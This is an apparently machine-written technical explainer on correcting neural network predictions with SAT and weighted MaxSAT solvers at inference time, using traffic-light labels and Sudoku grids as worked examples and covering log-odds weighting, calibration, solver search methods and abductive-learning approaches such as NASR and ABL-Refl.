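# Correcting neural network outputs with a SAT solver at inference time

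## What does it mean to correct a neural network with a SAT solver?

A neural network learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, into labels or symbols. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that those labels are consistent with one another. Correcting a network with a SAT solver means passing its output, each time someone uses the network, to a separate program that checks it against a written list of rules. If the output breaks a rule, the program changes the output to satisfy all the rules, without changing the network itself.

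For example, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, trained six video models to label street videos made for research on self-driving cars. In these videos, each road user or signal has a box around it with labels from a set of 41. All six models labelled some traffic light as both red and green. The rule against this fits in one line, but the models learned only from examples, and more than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule of this kind.

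For each video frame, the network produces a raw prediction, which is its output before any correction, such as "traffic light, red, green". The solver checks this against the knowledge base, the written set of rules that every valid output must obey, and finds that the rules don't allow red and green together. It then returns a corrected prediction, such as "traffic light, red", and only this version reaches the software that steers the car.

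Using a solver to fix even occasional errors can be justified because, in many uses, one broken rule spoils the whole output. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends drug combinations. If it prescribes two drugs that must never be combined, its good average accuracy doesn't help the patient.

### From scores to facts

A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that finds true/false values satisfying every rule in a logical formula, or proves that none exist. It works only with true/false values, but a network produces numbers, so the network's outputs have to be translated for the solver.

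For the road scenes, the network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, the user picks a threshold, and every label that scores above it counts as true. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the network gives one box 0.80 for red, 0.55 for green and 0.10 for amber. This makes red and green true and amber false, with confidences of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.90 (one minus amber's score). A threshold of 0.6 would have removed the clash between red and green, but it wouldn't solve the general problem. Some rules require labels to be present, such as the rule that every box must contain at least one road user or traffic light, and a strict threshold can break those rules.

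A digit takes more work to encode, because a network that reads a handwritten Sudoku digit produces nine probabilities, one for each value from 1 to 9, while each fact in the solver can only be true or false. The usual solution is to represent each cell with nine facts, "this cell is 1", "this cell is 2", and so on up to 9, and require that exactly one of them be true. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, builds this rule from one statement that at least one of the facts is true and, for every pair of facts, a statement that they are not both true. Nine facts make 36 pairs, so each cell needs 37 statements, and a full grid of 81 cells needs 729 facts and 2,997 statements, not counting the rules for rows, columns and boxes. Without the "at least one" statements, the solver could satisfy all the other rules by leaving the grid empty.

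These numbers are less of a problem than they look, since modern solvers can often handle tens of thousands of facts and millions of statements, according to the tutorial. But the encoding is still a burden, and Konathala and colleagues list it among the reasons why an earlier method, which builds the rules into the network, fails on large problems.

### Clauses, hard and soft

The statements are clauses. A clause is true when at least one of several listed facts, or their negations, is true. The traffic-light rule becomes "not red, or not green". An if-then rule such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist" becomes "not crossing, or pedestrian, or cyclist", because the only way to break the rule is to be crossing while being neither. One can rewrite any formula of true/false logic as a list of clauses, and most solvers take their input in that form. The road-scene knowledge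 base has 243 clauses. Most are very short, including 214 that only rule out two labels occurring together, but the longest lists 15 labels.

A hard constraint is a rule that may never be broken, however confident the network is, while a soft constraint is a preference that may be broken for a stated penalty. In the example, "not red, or not green" is hard. The network's outputs, "red" and "green", are soft clauses of one fact each, with weights 0.80 and 0.55. No assignment satisfies all three clauses, so the solver drops green, which has the lower weight. This is an instance of weighted MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying every hard clause while minimizing the total weight of the broken soft clauses. Another method keeps most of the network's symbols fixed and has the solver refill only those marked by an error flag, a yes/no value for each symbol that indicates whether to replace it.

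People have to judge which rules should be hard constraints, and the choice is not always obvious. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere. They also left out the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because they kept only rules that every label in the dataset obeyed, and some of the human-made labels broke this one by mistake. Their knowledge base therefore captures somewhat less than they knew to be true.

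### How the solver reaches an answer

*Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) describes how successful solvers work. They guess a value, propagate its consequences, learn a new clause from any conflict, and backtrack. Trying every combination of true and false instead would mean checking about 2.2 trillion combinations per box with 41 labels.

A scrap of Sudoku is enough to follow the whole process. Cells A, B and C all lie in the top row, A in the left-hand box, B and C in the middle box. Suppose the digits already on the board leave B and C as the only places in the middle box where a 7 can go. Write A7 for "cell A holds a 7", and likewise for the others. That gives three clauses:

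- not A7, or not B7 (they share a row)
- not A7, or not C7 (they share a row)
- B7, or C7 (the middle box needs a 7)

The solver first guesses that A7 is true. Then "not A7, or not B7" can hold only if B7 is false, and "not A7, or not C7" can hold only if C7 is false. Deriving these forced values is called unit propagation, and it takes very little computation. Here it leads to a conflict, because B7 and C7 are both false but "B7, or C7" requires at least one of them to be true.

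It next works out the cause, by merging clauses. B7 cannot be both true and false, so "B7, or C7" together with "not A7, or not B7" yields "not A7, or C7". Merging that with "not A7, or not C7" removes C7 as well and leaves the single statement "not A7". This is a new clause, and a sound one, since it follows from the original three. The solver adds it to the list, undoes its guess and sets A7 to false. Both row clauses now hold. Only "B7, or C7" remains open; the solver guesses that B7 is true, and every clause is satisfied. (These three clauses leave C7 free. In the full puzzle the rule that B and C cannot both be 7 would settle it.)

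The learned statement saves no work in an example with only three clauses. In a long search, it stays on the list and stops the solver from reaching the same dead end again. It can also send the solver back past several guesses that didn't contribute to the dead end, to the one that caused it. For comparison, RBC Borealis' *SAT Solvers II* works through a formula with four facts and seven clauses, where plain search tests 15 of the 16 possible combinations before it finds a valid one.

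The same example shows why correction needs a solver and not just a checker. Suppose the network had read a 7 in cell A, and the system passed this to the solver as an accepted fact. A program that only looks for duplicates would find nothing wrong, because no other 7 stands in that row, column or box. The solver would make the same forced moves and reach the same conflict. With no guess to undo this time, it would report that the rules and accepted facts are unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment can satisfy them together. Marques-Silva and colleagues explain that clause learning leaves the method sound and complete. If the solver returns an assignment, that assignment obeys every clause, and if it reports that none exists, none does, though neither property limits how long the solver takes to answer.

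### Consistent and correct

The solver guarantees only that an output is consistent, meaning that it obeys every rule in the knowledge base. A consistent output can still be wrong about the world. For example, if the light in the video is green but the network scores only red above the threshold, the prediction is wrong but breaks no rule, so the solver leaves it unchanged.

Correction can even make a prediction less accurate. Suppose again that the light is green and the scores are the earlier ones, 0.80 for red and 0.55 for green. The raw prediction contains both labels, which can't both be true, but only red is wrong. The corrected prediction keeps red and drops green, so two of the box's labels are now wrong instead of one. The solver worked correctly, but it chose between the labels by the network's confidence, which was higher for the wrong one.

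How well consistency ensures correctness depends on how many answers the rules allow. Giunchiglia and colleagues calculate that their 243 rules cut the possible label sets for each box from 2.2 trillion to 4,985,868, any of which would pass the check. A properly made Sudoku, by contrast, has only one solution, so a grid that obeys the rules and keeps the printed clues must be right, provided the system has read the clues correctly.

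All this assumes that the rules are good. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), which studies rules that language models write, explains that incorrect rules can exclude valid predictions, while weak or incomplete rules can let invalid ones through. It adds that the damage is more severe when the rules determine which outputs are possible than when they only influence training.

### After training, during training, or inside the weights

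Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The usual way to use rules in training is to add a penalty to the loss for each rule. The penalty is zero when the network's scores fully satisfy the rule and grows as they depart from it. This pushes the network towards satisfying the rules and may help it learn the task better. But the network can still break a rule on a new input, and the penalties that Giunchiglia and colleagues tried did not significantly reduce the number of rule-breaking predictions.

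Unlike training with penalties, correction after training guarantees that the final output obeys the rules. It also works on a network that its owner cannot inspect or alter, such as a model bought from another company. But the network learns nothing from being corrected, so it will repeat its mistakes and the solver will have to fix them each time. The two approaches can also be used together.

Solvers are hard to include in the training loop because training works by tracing how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, while a solver's answer stays the same and then jumps. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) describes enforcing the rules only at inference time, when the network is in use, as a simple workaround. CASPER instead compiles the rules in advance into a final layer of the network, which shifts the scores just enough for the top-scoring values to be valid. Training can pass through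 this layer, which also guarantees consistency without a solver searching for an answer on each input.

Some networks may not need enforcement. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks with known rules. When the outputs were true/false facts, a model with no access to the rules had the best accuracy and almost no violations, because it had learned the rules from the data. The few remaining violations may be acceptable in tagging photographs but are harder to accept in prescribing drugs.

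A SAT solver corrects a single output without changing the network's weights. An engineer who edits the weights changes how the network answers some question from then on, and risks changing its other answers too.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were correcting classifiers in this way before the current wave of neural networks, with a different kind of solver. In 2004 Roth and Yih, in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, trained one classifier to label names in a sentence as people, places or organisations, and another to label relations between them, such as "kill" or "live in". Neither had access to the other's labels, so the results could clash. For example, a "kill" relation needs two people, but one of the names might have been labelled a place. Roth and Yih gave every possible label a 0/1 variable, with exactly one label allowed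 per name or relation. Choosing a label to which the classifier had given probability p added a penalty of −log p, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The penalty for breaking a rule was infinite, or in practice a very large number. An integer programming package, which minimises a sum over whole-number variables, then found the most probable labelling that obeyed the rules. In effect, the rules were hard constraints and the classifiers' probabilities were soft ones. Because the rules were applied only at decision time, Roth and Yih could add one for a particular question without retraining anything.

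Abductive learning applies logical reasoning to the outputs of neural networks. Abduction means inferring missing facts that fit both the rules and the facts already accepted. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) set out the idea, and *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019) gave a fuller version. The system had to read images of handwritten equations whose arithmetic rules were unknown. An untrained network might read five symbols as 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which cannot be an equation because it has no operator. The system blanked the second and fourth symbols, and a logic program filled them in as "+" and "=", inferring that 1+1=1 could hold in this arithmetic. The revised symbols then served as labels for retraining the network. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies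 by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) applied the method at inference, using error flags to mark suspect symbols and a SAT solver to replace them.

Hu and colleagues compare their method to human thought, with the network as fast, intuitive "System 1" and the solver as slow, deliberate "System 2", terms made famous by Daniel Kahneman. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the theory to work by Wason and Evans. It also reports Keren and Schul's objection that the traits assigned to each system do not always occur together in experiments, since a process can be fast yet deliberate. The solver is an example, taking at most about a thousandth of a second on the road scenes. The analogy also omits the effect of practice. In the account of Kahneman's theory given by *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), problems that at first need System 2 can pass over time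 to System 1. Abductive learning does something similar by using the corrections to retrain the network, whereas a network that a solver corrects only at inference does not improve at the task.

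## How does a solver find the closest output that obeys the rules?

There are usually several ways to repair a raw prediction that breaks a rule, so the solver needs a measure of which is best. It usually returns the output with the highest probability under the network among those that obey the knowledge base. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, call this "semantic conditioning at inference". DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with logic programs, picks its final answers the same way, according to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026).

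An output is a combination of labels, but the network gives a probability only for each label separately. The standard approach is to assume that the labels are independent, so that the probability of a combination is the product of its labels' probabilities. Finding the most probable valid output then becomes a weighted MaxSAT problem.

### From probabilities to weights

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, so that every label in the raw prediction takes its more probable value. The raw prediction is then at least as probable as any other combination. Every other combination differs from it by one or more flipped labels, and each flip divides the probability of the whole output by the odds of the label's original value, which are p/(1−p) if it was true and (1−p)/p if it was false. For example, if the network gives a label a probability of 0.8, changing it from true to false replaces a factor of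 0.8 with 0.2 and makes the whole output four times less probable.

Odds multiply, while a MaxSAT solver adds up weights, and taking logarithms turns the one into the other:

−log P(output) = −log P(raw prediction) + the sum, over the flipped labels, of |log(p/(1−p))|

The first term on the right is the same for every output, so the most probable valid output is the one whose flipped labels have the smallest total weight. The rules stay hard clauses, and the soft clause for each label's raw value gets the weight |log(p/(1−p))|. With natural logarithms, a label at 0.99 weighs 4.6 and a label at 0.5 weighs 0, since the network rates both values equally likely. A typical classifier of this kind already computes log(p/(1−p)) as a raw score for each label before converting it to a probability, so the weight is the absolute value of that score.

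If the raw prediction already obeys every rule, the solver returns it unchanged, because no other valid output is closer. Ledaguenel and colleagues use this to show that correction never turns a completely right output into a wrong one, as long as the true labels obey the rules. This guarantee doesn't cover partly right outputs, such as the earlier one in which the solver dropped the correct green.

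The formula also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, a label with probability 0.55 counts as false even though it is more likely to be true. Flipping it to true would raise the output's probability, but the formula would wrongly penalize the flip.

A digit has nine possible values instead of two, so there is no single way to flip it. *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues, 2020) assigns a penalty of −log p to every possible value of every handwritten Sudoku clue, where p is the network's probability for that value, much as Roth and Yih had done for the labels in a sentence. The solver looks for the valid grid with the lowest total penalty. Cells that were blank in the puzzle have no image, so they add nothing to the total whichever digit they receive.

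### A traffic light with three labels

Suppose a network gives one box scores of 0.70 for red, 0.60 for green and 0.45 for traffic light. The knowledge base has three rules: nothing is both red and green, anything red is a traffic light, and anything green is a traffic light. The raw prediction is "red, green, not a traffic light", which breaks all three.

The weights are log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847 for red, log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 for green and |log(0.45/0.55)| = 0.201 for traffic light. No single flip is enough. Dropping green leaves something red that is not a traffic light, dropping red leaves the same problem with green, and adding traffic light leaves red and green together. Four of the eight combinations obey the rules:

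| Valid output | Labels flipped | Total weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red traffic light | green, traffic light | 0.606 | 0.126 |
| green traffic light | red, traffic light | 1.048 | 0.081 |
| none of the three labels | red, green | 1.253 | 0.066 |
| traffic light, no colour | all three | 1.453 | 0.054 |

The solver returns the red traffic light. Multiplying the probabilities directly (0.70 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.126 for the top row) ranks the outputs in the same order as the weights. Counting flips alone would not have been enough to choose one, because the first three outputs each need two.

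The winning output, a red traffic light, is the most likely of the four valid outputs, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right, even if we take the network's probabilities at face value. The four valid outputs have a total probability of 0.327, and the other 0.673 belongs to combinations that the rules exclude. Given that the rules hold, the red traffic light has a probability of 0.126/0.327, or about 39%.

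Conditioning on the rules also changes the probability of each label. Two of the rules raise traffic light from 0.45 to 0.80, while red falls from 0.70 to 0.39 and green from 0.60 to 0.25. The answer with the highest expected number of correct labels is therefore "traffic light, no colour", which is the least probable of the four valid outputs. The MaxSAT formulation is meant to find the most probable whole output, which can differ from the answer that is best label by label.

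A MaxSAT solver doesn't calculate the 39%. That requires adding up the probabilities of all the valid outputs, which is generally much harder than finding the best one. The gap in cost between the best and second-best outputs is an indicator that is easier to calculate. RC2, a solver included in the Python library PySAT, can list valid outputs in order of increasing cost. Here the second output's cost is 0.442 higher than the first's, so the first is only about 1.6 times as probable.

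Some software that uses the output needs a score for each label, so someone has to choose new scores for the flipped labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues set these scores 0.001 past the threshold, so that flipped labels rank as the least certain. In this example, traffic light would get 0.501, well below the 0.80 that follows from the rules.

### Other choices of weight

The worked example in the previous section used the network's confidences, 0.80 and 0.55, directly as weights. This works when two labels conflict and one must be dropped, because only the order of the weights matters. It can give the wrong answer when the solver must choose between changing one label and changing several. Suppose a label scores 0.95 and the rules require two other labels with it, each of which scores 0.45. The solver can drop the first label or add the other two. With confidences as weights, the penalty is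 0.95 for dropping the first and 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for adding the other two, so the solver drops the first. With log-odds weights, the penalties are 2.94 and 0.40, so the solver adds the other two, which gives an output almost 13 times as probable as the other option.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three sets of weights on the road scenes, none of them the log-odds. One set gave every label a weight of 1, so that the solver changes as few labels as possible. Only this set, which ignores the network's confidence in each label, lowered the models' accuracy.

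Another set of weights uses each label's average precision, a measure between 0 and 1 of how well the network's scores for that label pick out the boxes that have it. This gives more weight to labels the network usually predicts well, but doesn't account for its scores on the current image. If the network predicts "red, green, not a traffic light" for two boxes, both get the same repair, even if red scored 0.51 in one and 0.99 in the other. The last set multiplies average precision by the network's confidence.

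Weighting each label's confidence by its average precision can change which output the solver picks. Suppose the average precisions in the traffic-light example were 0.3 for red, 0.6 for green and 0.5 for traffic light. Multiplying by the confidences gives weights of 0.21, 0.36 and 0.275. The valid output with the lowest total weight of changed labels is now the green traffic light, with a total of 0.485, compared with 0.635 for the red one. That is reasonable if the network often detects red where there is none. But the total is no longer the logarithm of a probability, so the solver's answer is "closest" only according to the chosen weights.

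### Overconfident networks

The log-odds weights are right only if the network's probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated network, for example, labels given a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about their top choice, as Mulamba and colleagues note, and the solver cannot detect this.

Suppose the light is red only 55% of the time when the network gives red 0.70. The correct weight for red is then 0.201, not 0.847. The red traffic light still has a penalty of 0.606, but the penalty for the green one falls to 0.401, so with a calibrated network the solver would have chosen green.

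Overconfidence causes this problem only when it is uneven. The simplest remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number. That shrinks all the differences between the totals by the same factor, so the order of the outputs stays the same and the solver returns the same answer, including for nine-valued digits. Temperature scaling would still make the 39% more trustworthy.

Mulamba and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which adjusts and mixes the scores of the different digits and can therefore change how the digits rank. It gave the best-calibrated digit reader of the three methods they compared. With calibrated probabilities, their solver got 94.3% of Sudoku grids right, up from 92.9%. Part of that gain may have come from more accurate digit reading rather than better calibration, since matrix scaling also raised the digit reader's accuracy from 96.75% to 96.93%.

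The experiment also suggests why the small probabilities matter. In the grids the solver got right, it used the network's first choice of digit about 95% of the time and its second choice nearly 4% of the time, but in 42 cases it used a digit the network ranked eighth or ninth out of nine. Ordinary use of a classifier ignores these low probabilities, so errors in them do no harm until a solver weighs one digit against another.

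### What the independence assumption costs

The solver can choose a less likely output even when each label's probability is perfectly calibrated, because the probabilities of single labels don't determine the probabilities of combinations. Suppose a parked van hides part of the road. There is a 40% chance that nobody is behind it, a 30% chance that a pedestrian is standing there and a 30% chance that a pedestrian is crossing. A calibrated network would give "pedestrian" 0.6 and "crossing" 0.3. Multiplying as if the labels were independent gives a standing pedestrian 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and an empty road 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The solver keeps the raw prediction of a standing pedestrian because it breaks no rule, although an empty road is more likely.

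*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) states the general condition under which independent probabilities can express the truth. They can do so if the input determines the labels, because every probability is then 0 or 1. If part of the view is blocked, or a planner lacks some information, the labels can depend on one another in ways that independent probabilities cannot represent. Hard rules capture some of these dependencies by removing impossible combinations, but not those that hold only most of the time.

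*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes van Krieken and colleagues' earlier criticism of the independence assumption. It attributes their conclusions to a non-standard definition of the training penalty that leaves out negative examples, and it reports experiments in which the assumption helped learning. These arguments concern training, so they don't resolve the van example, where the network has learned each label perfectly and the error comes from multiplying the label probabilities.

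### How the search works

MaxSAT solvers take whole numbers as weights, so the user multiplies the log-odds by a constant and rounds. Multiplying by a thousand turns the weights in the traffic-light example into 847, 405 and 201. With 41 labels, rounding can change the difference between two totals by at most about 0.02 on the original scale, which matters only for near-ties. A hard clause can then be written as an ordinary clause with a very large weight, by convention one more than the sum of all the soft weights. *Advancing Weighted Partial MaxSAT Solving via Differentiable GPU Guidance* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also follows this convention. In the traffic-light example the weight is 1,454, so breaking a single rule adds a larger penalty than flipping every label.

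Giunchiglia and colleagues used a solver called MaxHS, which works by the method of implicit hitting sets. It combines a SAT solver with an optimiser. The SAT solver looks for unsatisfiable cores, which are groups of soft clauses that cannot all hold under the rules. The optimiser then finds the cheapest set of soft clauses to give up that includes at least one from every core found so far. On the example, it could go like this:

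- The SAT solver tries to keep all three raw values and fails. It returns a core, say "red" and "green". The cheapest way to break up this core is to give up "green", for 405.
- The SAT solver tries to keep "red" and "not a traffic light" and fails again, which makes these two the next core. Giving up "red" would deal with both cores, for 847. Giving up "green" and "not a traffic light" also deals with both and costs only 606, so the optimiser picks that.
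- The SAT solver tries to keep just "red". It succeeds, with green false and traffic light true.

Every valid output has to give up something from each core, and the lowest penalty for doing so is 606. The red traffic light has a penalty of 606, so no valid output has a lower one. The solver has proved this without checking the other three valid outputs.

Other exact solvers work differently. RC2 also begins by assuming that every soft clause holds, but it relaxes each core a little and tries again until the SAT solver finds an assignment. Solution-improving solvers start from any valid output, such as "none of the three labels" at 1,252, and keep asking the SAT solver for a closer one until it proves that none exists. Branch-and-bound solvers, described by Morgado, Heras and colleagues in *Iterative and Core-Guided MaxSAT Solving*, fix one value at a time and abandon a set of choices once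 it can't lead to a better output than the best so far. On large problems people often use "anytime" solvers, which return the best output they have found when time runs out. That output obeys the rules, but a closer one may exist.

This assumes that the solver has no bugs. Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, generated millions of random formulas and found failures in almost all of the 43 solvers they tested. Justus, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Revising the Implicit Hitting Set Solver MaxHS*, tested the 2022 version of MaxHS and counted more than 31,000 wrong results on formulas with moderate weights. The testers designed their formulas to break solvers, so these counts are weak evidence of how often a solver would fail on a small road-scene formula. The revised MaxHS, with its usual optimiser, gave no wrong results on the moderate-weight formulas. It still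 gave wrong results when the weights added up to more than about four billion, because the optimiser rounds very large numbers, which is a good reason to scale the log-odds by a thousand rather than a trillion.

Checking that an output obeys the rules is easy because one only has to go through the clauses, but checking that no closer output exists is much harder. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2026), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving*, adapted a leading solver to write a proof of each answer with little overhead, but checking the proofs remains difficult.

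### Fixing one label at a time

Konathala and colleagues define "closest" differently. Their layer goes through the variables in an order that the user sets, and gives each one the highest-scoring value that the rules and the earlier choices allow. It then changes the probabilities as little as possible, measured by squared distance, so that the chosen value has the highest probability. If a shape has to be yellow and the network gives yellow 0.3, red 0.5 and blue 0.2, the layer returns about 0.405 for yellow, 0.395 for red and 0.2 for blue. Because the rules are compiled, an early choice never leaves a later variable without an allowed value.

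Without a search, the answer depends on the order in which the labels are set. In the traffic-light example, if red is set first, it stays true, so green has to be false and traffic light has to be true, which is also the MaxSAT answer. If green is set first, the result is a green traffic light. If traffic light is set first, it stays false because its probability is 0.45, so red and green must be false too. This output, with none of the three labels, is about half as probable as the best one. All three outputs obey the rules, and each comes from choosing the closest allowed value at every step.

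### When the rules contradict one another

If no assignment satisfies the hard clauses, there is no closest valid output, and RC2 returns an empty result. Konathala and colleagues' layer flags the problem earlier, while compiling the rules and before it receives any input. The network can't cause this failure as long as its predictions are soft clauses, because the solver can override all of them. If the knowledge base is fixed, checking it once before deployment is enough.

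Treating the network's predictions as hard facts can leave the solver with no valid output. When Mulamba and colleagues did this with the network's reading of every Sudoku clue, 84% of the grids had no solution. When they gave the solver the probabilities instead, every grid had one.

A partial contradiction is harder to notice. Suppose somebody adds the rule "nothing red is a traffic light" to the three rules of the example, perhaps by mistyping an existing one. Together with "anything red is a traffic light", it means that nothing can be red. The rules can still be satisfied using the other labels, so the solver gives no warning. It returns a green traffic light, at a cost of 1.048, and can never return a red one. To catch this, whoever writes the rules can use the SAT solver to check, for each label, whether any valid output contains it.

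## How can a network learn which of its outputs to hand to the solver?

Weighted MaxSAT can change any label in the network's raw prediction. The other main correction method keeps most of the prediction fixed. It flags the symbols that are probably wrong, deletes them, and has the solver fill the gaps by abduction, so the result depends on flagging the right symbols.

In a 4×4 Sudoku, each row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4 once each. Suppose the correct grid has the rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321, and the network's only mistake is a 2 in the third cell of the top row, making that row 1224.

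If the flag falls on the third cell, the solver gets 1, 2, blank, 4 and fills in a 3, which makes the whole grid correct. If the flag falls on the second cell, the solver gets 1, blank, 2, 4. A solver with only the row rule would again fill in a 3 and return 1, 3, 2, 4, but the second column already has a 3 further down, and the third column has two 2s. A solver that has all the rules and takes the other cells as given would report that no solution exists.

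### Searching for the symbols to blank

Abductive learning originally found the suspect symbols by trial and error. The system picked a set of positions in the raw prediction, blanked them, and queried the knowledge base to see whether the solver could fill them in. If it couldn't, the system tried another set. Hu and colleagues call this step consistency optimisation. Versions of abductive learning before theirs repeated it for every new input.

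The system can either keep or blank each position, so n positions have 2^n possible sets of positions to blank. The five-symbol equations of the earlier abductive learning work have 32. The top row of the small Sudoku has 16, and under the row rule alone 12 of them work, namely every set that includes the second or third cell. A full 9×9 grid has 2^81, or about 2.4 × 10^24, and trying them all at a billion queries per second would take about 77 million years.

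Trying small sets first helps only if the network makes very few mistakes. There are about 89,000 ways to blank three or fewer cells of a 9×9 grid, but about 1.9 trillion ways to blank exactly ten. Practical searches don't try every set, but they learn little from each attempt because the knowledge base returns only how consistent that attempt is. Hu and colleagues estimate that a search could need more than a billion queries for one Sudoku, and that the approach is usually limited to outputs with fewer than ten symbols. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025), which proposes a faster form of abductive learning, measures time in queries because each query runs the solver.

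Several sets may work, so one must be chosen. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes listing every candidate that fits the rules and then selecting the one that best matches the network's current prediction. For the row 1, 2, 2, 4 there are 24 candidates, one for each ordering of the four digits. Two of them, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, differ from the raw prediction in a single cell, so only the network's probabilities can decide between them.

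A wrong choice also does damage beyond the one input, because abductive learning retrains the network on the revised predictions, so any wrong revision becomes a false label. In *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to predicting how cells respond to changes in their genes, revision and retraining can repeat until the results settle or a preset number of rounds has passed.

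### A separate network for the mask

Cornelio, Stuehmer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Where and When to Reason in Neuro-Symbolic Inference*, replaced the search with a network that predicts which symbols to blank. Their method, Neural Attention for Symbolic Reasoning (NASR), has three parts that run one after another:

- A solver network produces a complete raw prediction, such as a filled Sudoku grid.
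- A mask network goes through that prediction and marks the cells that probably break the rules. The system deletes the marked cells by assigning them to an extra "masked" class, alongside the nine digits.
- A symbolic solver fills the masked cells with values that satisfy the rules, and leaves the others as they are.

When the Sudoku is given as an image, another network reads the handwritten clues before the solver network completes the grid. In this version, a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, does the job of the SAT solver. Cornelio and colleagues also applied NASR to photographs in which the objects already had boxes and labels. The network had to predict the relation between two objects, and the rules came from a list of which kinds of object each relation can connect.

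Training the mask network requires examples of wrong grids with the wrong cells marked, and real ones are scarce. Researchers can make synthetic examples by changing random digits in a valid grid, so they know exactly which cells the mask should cover. Hu and colleagues report that NASR's mask network, a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), is trained in advance on a large set of such examples. However, random changes may not resemble the solver network's real mistakes.

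NASR also uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries an action, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Unlike ordinary training, this method doesn't have to send error signals back through the symbolic solver, because it only needs a score for the final result.

NASR's design is modular, so researchers can swap its parts. Cornelio and colleagues replaced their own solver network with SATNet, a network with an approximate MaxSAT solver built into it. In 2026 Konathala and colleagues kept NASR's pipeline but added their rule-enforcing layer after the solver network, which applied the no-duplicates rule to each row, column and box before the mask network ran. They also tried a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as the solver network. The mask was still useful after the layer. With NASR's own solver network, the share of correct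 grids rose from 66% after the layer to about 85% at the end of the pipeline. A mask network that only detected duplicates would have had little left to do after the layer, so it probably also helps by picking out wrong cells that are not obviously inconsistent.

### Flags from the same network

Hu and colleagues' method, Abductive Reflection (ABL-Refl), produces the flags inside the network that makes the prediction. Most of that network is a "body", which turns the input x into a list of numbers called an embedding. For Sudokus given as digits, the body is a graph neural network, in which cells exchange information over eight rounds, and it produces 128 numbers for each cell. Two small layers then use the same embedding:

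- the output layer gives each cell a score for every digit, and the highest-scoring digits form the raw prediction ŷ;
- the reflection layer gives each cell a score for "keep" and for "replace", and the higher one sets the error flag r, which is 0 or 1.

The final output for position i follows a simple rule:

final output at i = ŷ_i if r_i = 0, or the value found by abduction if r_i = 1

If the network outputs 1, 2, 2, 4 for the top row with flags 0, 0, 1, 0, the first, second and fourth values pass through unchanged. The solver (the SAT solver MiniSAT in the Sudoku experiments) treats them as fixed and must find the third. The system calls the solver once regardless of output size, whereas the older search might call it a billion times.

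The flags also draw on more information than NASR's. NASR's mask network works from the predicted labels, while the reflection layer uses the embedding, which contains details of the input that the labels leave out. For example, the embedding might contain evidence that a handwritten digit was smudged, even though the output layer labeled it a 2. Hu and colleagues suggest this is one reason their flags caught more errors than NASR's on handwritten Sudokus. They did not test this explanation separately, and the two methods are also trained differently.

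### Learning the flags from the rules

Nobody tells the reflection layer which cells to flag. It learns from a score, Con, that measures how well a grid obeys the knowledge base. The system scores the raw prediction ŷ, then scores ŷ′, the same grid with the flagged cells removed, and takes the difference:

consistency gain = Con(ŷ′) − Con(ŷ)

For Sudoku, Hu and colleagues give a grid one point for each row, column and box without duplicates, and ten more if the whole grid is consistent. The points for partial success matter early in training, when nearly every grid breaks some rule both before and after flagging. If the score were simply 1 for a grid that obeys every rule and 0 for any other, the gain would nearly always be zero and the layer would have nothing to learn from.

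The 4×4 example has 12 rows, columns and boxes in total. The wrong 2 creates a duplicate in its row, its column and its box, so the raw prediction scores 9. Removing the wrong 2 clears all three duplicates and earns the bonus, which raises the score by 13 to 22. Removing the correct 2 next to it repairs only the row, which raises the score by 1 to 10. The row alone doesn't show which 2 is wrong, but the column and box do.

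To turn the gain into training, Hu and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It changes the network's weights θ along the gradient of the consistency loss:

gradient of the consistency loss = −(consistency gain) × ∇ log P(ŷ, r | x)

Here P(ŷ, r | x) is the probability the network assigns to this raw prediction and these flags together, and ∇ gives the direction in weight space that increases the log of that probability fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient of a loss, so a large gain makes the flags that produced it more likely.

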